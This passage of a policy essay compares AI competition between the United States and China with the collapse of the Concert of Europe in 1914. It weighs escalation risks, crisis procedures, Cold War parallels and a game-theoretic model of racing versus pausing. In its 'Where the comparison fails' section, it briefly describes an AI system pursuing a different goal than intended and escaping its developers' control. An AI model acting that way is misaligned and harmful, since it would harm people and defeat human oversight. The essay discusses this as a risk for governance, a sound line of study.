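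James Fearon, whose work on shifting power helps to explain Germany's fear of Russia, is doubtful too. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even very advanced AI would probably not let a state destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, replies in effect that the belief matters more than the fact, because a government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent could still attack. Schroeder's account of 1914 also depended on what governments believed. Nuclear weapons still weaken the comparison, because no leader today could expect to win a general war in a few months, as many did in 1914.

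### Habits carried from one arena to another

Schroeder believed that the powers learned in Africa and Asia to take what they could, and then behaved similarly in the Balkans. Kempkey and colleagues come closest to this idea when they argue that armies test military AI in small wars, that what they learn there spreads to other countries, and that this speeds up the arms race among great powers. They count 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the records began in 1946.

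The erosion of norms is one of five factors that recur in their account of how such conflicts could lead to catastrophe. It is not a route to war by itself. The others are poor information, less time for decisions, great powers' sense of threat, and the spread of AI capabilities. The place of norms is easiest to see in the formula they use for direct escalation, which multiplies four quantities:

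- how often small conflicts occur
- how often great powers join them on opposite sides
- how often this creates pressure to escalate
- how often attempts to calm the crisis fail

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten small wars break out in a decade. Great powers take opposite sides in half of them, and half of those become dangerous, for an average of 2.5 dangerous crises. If diplomacy fails in one dangerous crisis out of ten, the expected number of great-power wars is 0.25. If it fails in four out of ten, the expected number rises to 1, even though there are no more small wars than before. Schroeder made essentially this argument about 1914. The Balkans had been dangerous for decades, but the powers had become less able and less willing to contain the danger.

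Kempkey and colleagues assess whether AI is likely to raise or lower each of these quantities, but they do not estimate the quantities themselves. Their work therefore gives a reason to watch norms but little evidence of how far norms have already declined. They also do not say that governments carry habits from one field to another. That is an inference, and the best candidate for an example is the American decision to let Nvidia sell stronger chips to China for a share of the revenue. A government that gets used to trading security rules for money may treat later agreements on AI the same way.

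Fear can also spread from one arena to another without governments changing their habits. Ferguson thinks press reports have exaggerated what AI did for American forces in the 2026 war with Iran, but must still have alarmed America's adversaries. It is hard to tell from outside whether a government has learned bad habits or is simply frightened, and historians have the same difficulty with Schroeder's argument about empire.

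### Early use of crisis procedures

Schroeder thought the best proof that the Concert had stopped working was that nobody called on it for twenty-five days in July 1914. Officials reacted to Mythos much more quickly. According to Karpf, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks on 7 April 2026, partly to discuss the model. Regulators in other countries responded within days.

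That is a good record by the standard of 1914, but all of these governments were on friendly terms. A crisis between the United States and China would be harder to manage, and almost no procedures exist for one. Rendall and colleagues observe that the superpowers took decades to develop ways of managing the risk of nuclear war and have nothing similar for AI more advanced than people. The Paris Call does not fill this gap, since neither the United States nor China signed it.

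Two sources expect the procedures to come late. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically possible only when the costs of inaction grow too great. ISS African Futures likewise fears that effective governance will follow a major AI crisis, by which time it may be too late. Neither compares this with July 1914, but the comparison suggests a further problem, that governments may decline to use a procedure they already have. Leaders in Vienna knew how to ask for a conference but did not want one, partly because the last had served them badly. An American–Chinese arrangement would need to prove useful to both governments in a small crisis before either would trust it in a large one.

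### Where the comparison fails

The greatest difference is that AI governance has no long-established concert that could break down. By 1914, Europe had practised joint diplomacy for almost a century, while promises about AI go back only to 2023. If these promises fail, their failure will be more like that of the many eighteenth-century peace plans that never took hold than like the breakdown of 1914.

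Schroeder's work on 1815 may be more useful for AI than his work on 1914, because it deals with how rivals first come to accept common rules. The victors did so after more than twenty years of war, which seems to support Chatham House, but Schroeder pointed out that earlier wars had exhausted Europe just as badly without producing a lasting settlement. On his evidence, a catastrophe might persuade governments to cooperate, but they would still have to know what kind of arrangement to build.

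AI companies are also subject to governments, whereas the great powers had no higher authority over them. Ferguson lists several American industries that accepted common rules backed by the state. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined a single safety institute. Stockbrokers have a supervisory body that a federal agency oversees. Governments could back common rules for frontier developers too, so a race between companies can continue only as long as governments allow it. Karpf's advice to build binding law is therefore sound for companies, even though the history behind it is doubtful. It is less useful for the United States and China, because no one could enforce the law between them.

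Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, such as special hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from large markets. The plan partly resembles the Concert, in which a few strong states made rules for everyone else. It also shares the Concert's weakness, since outsiders have little reason to respect rules they did not make. Unlike the Concert, however, a cartel can offer its members money.

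The last difference is that an AI system could cause enormous harm that no government or company had intended. European armies in 1914 did roughly what their governments ordered, and those orders led to the disaster. Rendall and colleagues explain that developers reward an AI system for what it does without knowing why it does it, so it may pursue a different goal when conditions change. It could harm people as a side effect of using resources they need, even if it did not hate them.

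Schroeder's theory does not account for an uncontrolled AI. He judged each government's conduct on the assumption that it had an interest in surviving within the system, and an uncontrolled AI would have no reason to keep rules that states had made for one another. But the risk of losing control of an AI gives rivals a common interest that Germany and Russia did not have. China could suffer as much as the United States if an American AI escaped control, whereas Germany would not have suffered if Russia had lost control of its army.

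### Cold War parallels

Ferguson has written at length about the First World War, but he never discusses 1914 or the Concert in his paper on AI. He draws his comparisons instead from the Cold War and from the struggles between American mafia families in the same years. He probably prefers the Cold War because two superpowers dominate AI, the technology may be a weapon of mass destruction, and the nuclear rivals eventually negotiated limits. He wants the United States and China to agree on controls for models as capable as Mythos, and he wants the American companies to stop releasing ever stronger models to the public. He thinks an agreement between the superpowers would also ease the pressure on the companies to compete so ruthlessly.

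Rendall and colleagues also take most of their parallels from the nuclear arms race, even though Matthew Rendall's earlier work was on the Concert. The nuclear arms race resembles AI more closely than 1914 does in the number of rivals and the scale of the danger, but less closely in the role of private companies, since governments owned the bombs. The comparison may also be too comforting, because Kempkey and colleagues attribute the absence of a great-power war in those decades to management that sometimes barely succeeded.

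ISS African Futures draws a more optimistic lesson from the same period. The United States used nuclear weapons when no other country had them. Once the Soviet Union reached parity, mutual fear prevented their use, and the two sides later negotiated. ISS African Futures argues that because China has nearly caught up in AI, rivalry may make the American and Chinese governments willing to accept rules. Ferguson agrees that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but thinks China needs an agreement now because it is behind.

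Europe before 1914 is a reason not to rely on parity to keep the peace. The two alliances were fairly evenly matched, so no government felt able to lose a partner. Parity between nuclear powers had a different effect because each could survive a first attack and still destroy the attacker. Nobody knows whether states competing in AI will be able to retaliate in this way. If a small lead lets a state disable its rival's systems, near-equality would make both sides more nervous.

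Sarah Kreps, in the RAND and Perry World House volume, offers another reason to think competition could help. She argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when each side is guessing at the other's abilities, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage answers that speed is itself the danger because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. The history of 1914 mostly supports Brundage. German generals knew a good deal about Russia's army and railways, including the year when their own war plan would stop working, and this knowledge made them more anxious to fight soon.

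### Could self-interest produce a moratorium?

Rivals may show restraint even without much goodwill. Greminger (2026) argues in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* that they have reason to cooperate because no responsible country wants a catastrophe. He cites ozone depletion, disease and nuclear proliferation as dangers that hostile states have managed together. He says China and the United States seem to be exploring ways to keep the strongest models from malign users, but admits that most efforts so far have been disjointed. Greminger directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, so his article and the centre's own report of growing agreement are not independent evidence.

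In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into a mathematical model. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause for safety. Winning safely is worth 1. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that everyone loses control, and the harm from this is labelled C. When evenly matched states both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. In one version of the model, a state that races alone raises its chance to about 82 per cent but risks catastrophe.

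Their formulas show how large C must be before a state prefers to pause. The figures below apply when the loser gets nothing and the technology is fairly predictable.

| Position | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 8.9 |
| Leader with an 80% chance of winning | C of at least 0.04 | C of at least 2.9 |
| Laggard with a 20% chance of winning | C of at least 3.1 | C of at least 14.8 |

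If two evenly matched states both think losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good, each will pause if it expects the other to pause and race otherwise, so the outcome depends entirely on trust. When one state is well ahead, the outcome depends mostly on the laggard. If both think losing control would be three times as bad as winning would be good, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. If they think it would be four times as bad, both pause.

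The model also provides an argument for Schroeder's idea of political equilibrium, though its designers do not make the connection. If the loser keeps half the value of winning instead of nothing, the laggard will join a pause once C reaches about 1.1, rather than 3.1. The Concert did something similar by guaranteeing every great power's existence and status, because a power that expected to survive a rival's success had less reason to gamble. Locking in an American lead would give rivals more reason to gamble.

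Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes expert warnings, the Bletchley Declaration, and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI endangered humanity. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. Governments also weigh that fear against the value of winning. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and a government that believes this values winning very highly.

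The model simplifies in other ways that favour a pause. It has only two players, who choose once, and it leaves out how either would verify that the other had stopped. It treats each state as one rational actor, although Roussel and colleagues accept that elections and party politics can lead a government away from its long-term interests. A state that pauses in the model can also still win, so the moratorium is a slower and safer race. The result refutes the claim that self-interest always favours racing, but it does not show how likely a moratorium is.

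Rendall and colleagues suggest a step that would need much less trust. A country that learned how to keep advanced AI under control could share the method with its rivals without waiting for them to promise anything. It would have the same reason to share as the United States had during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch would have harmed Americans too. But a method for making AI do what its owners want may also make it more useful to their armies.
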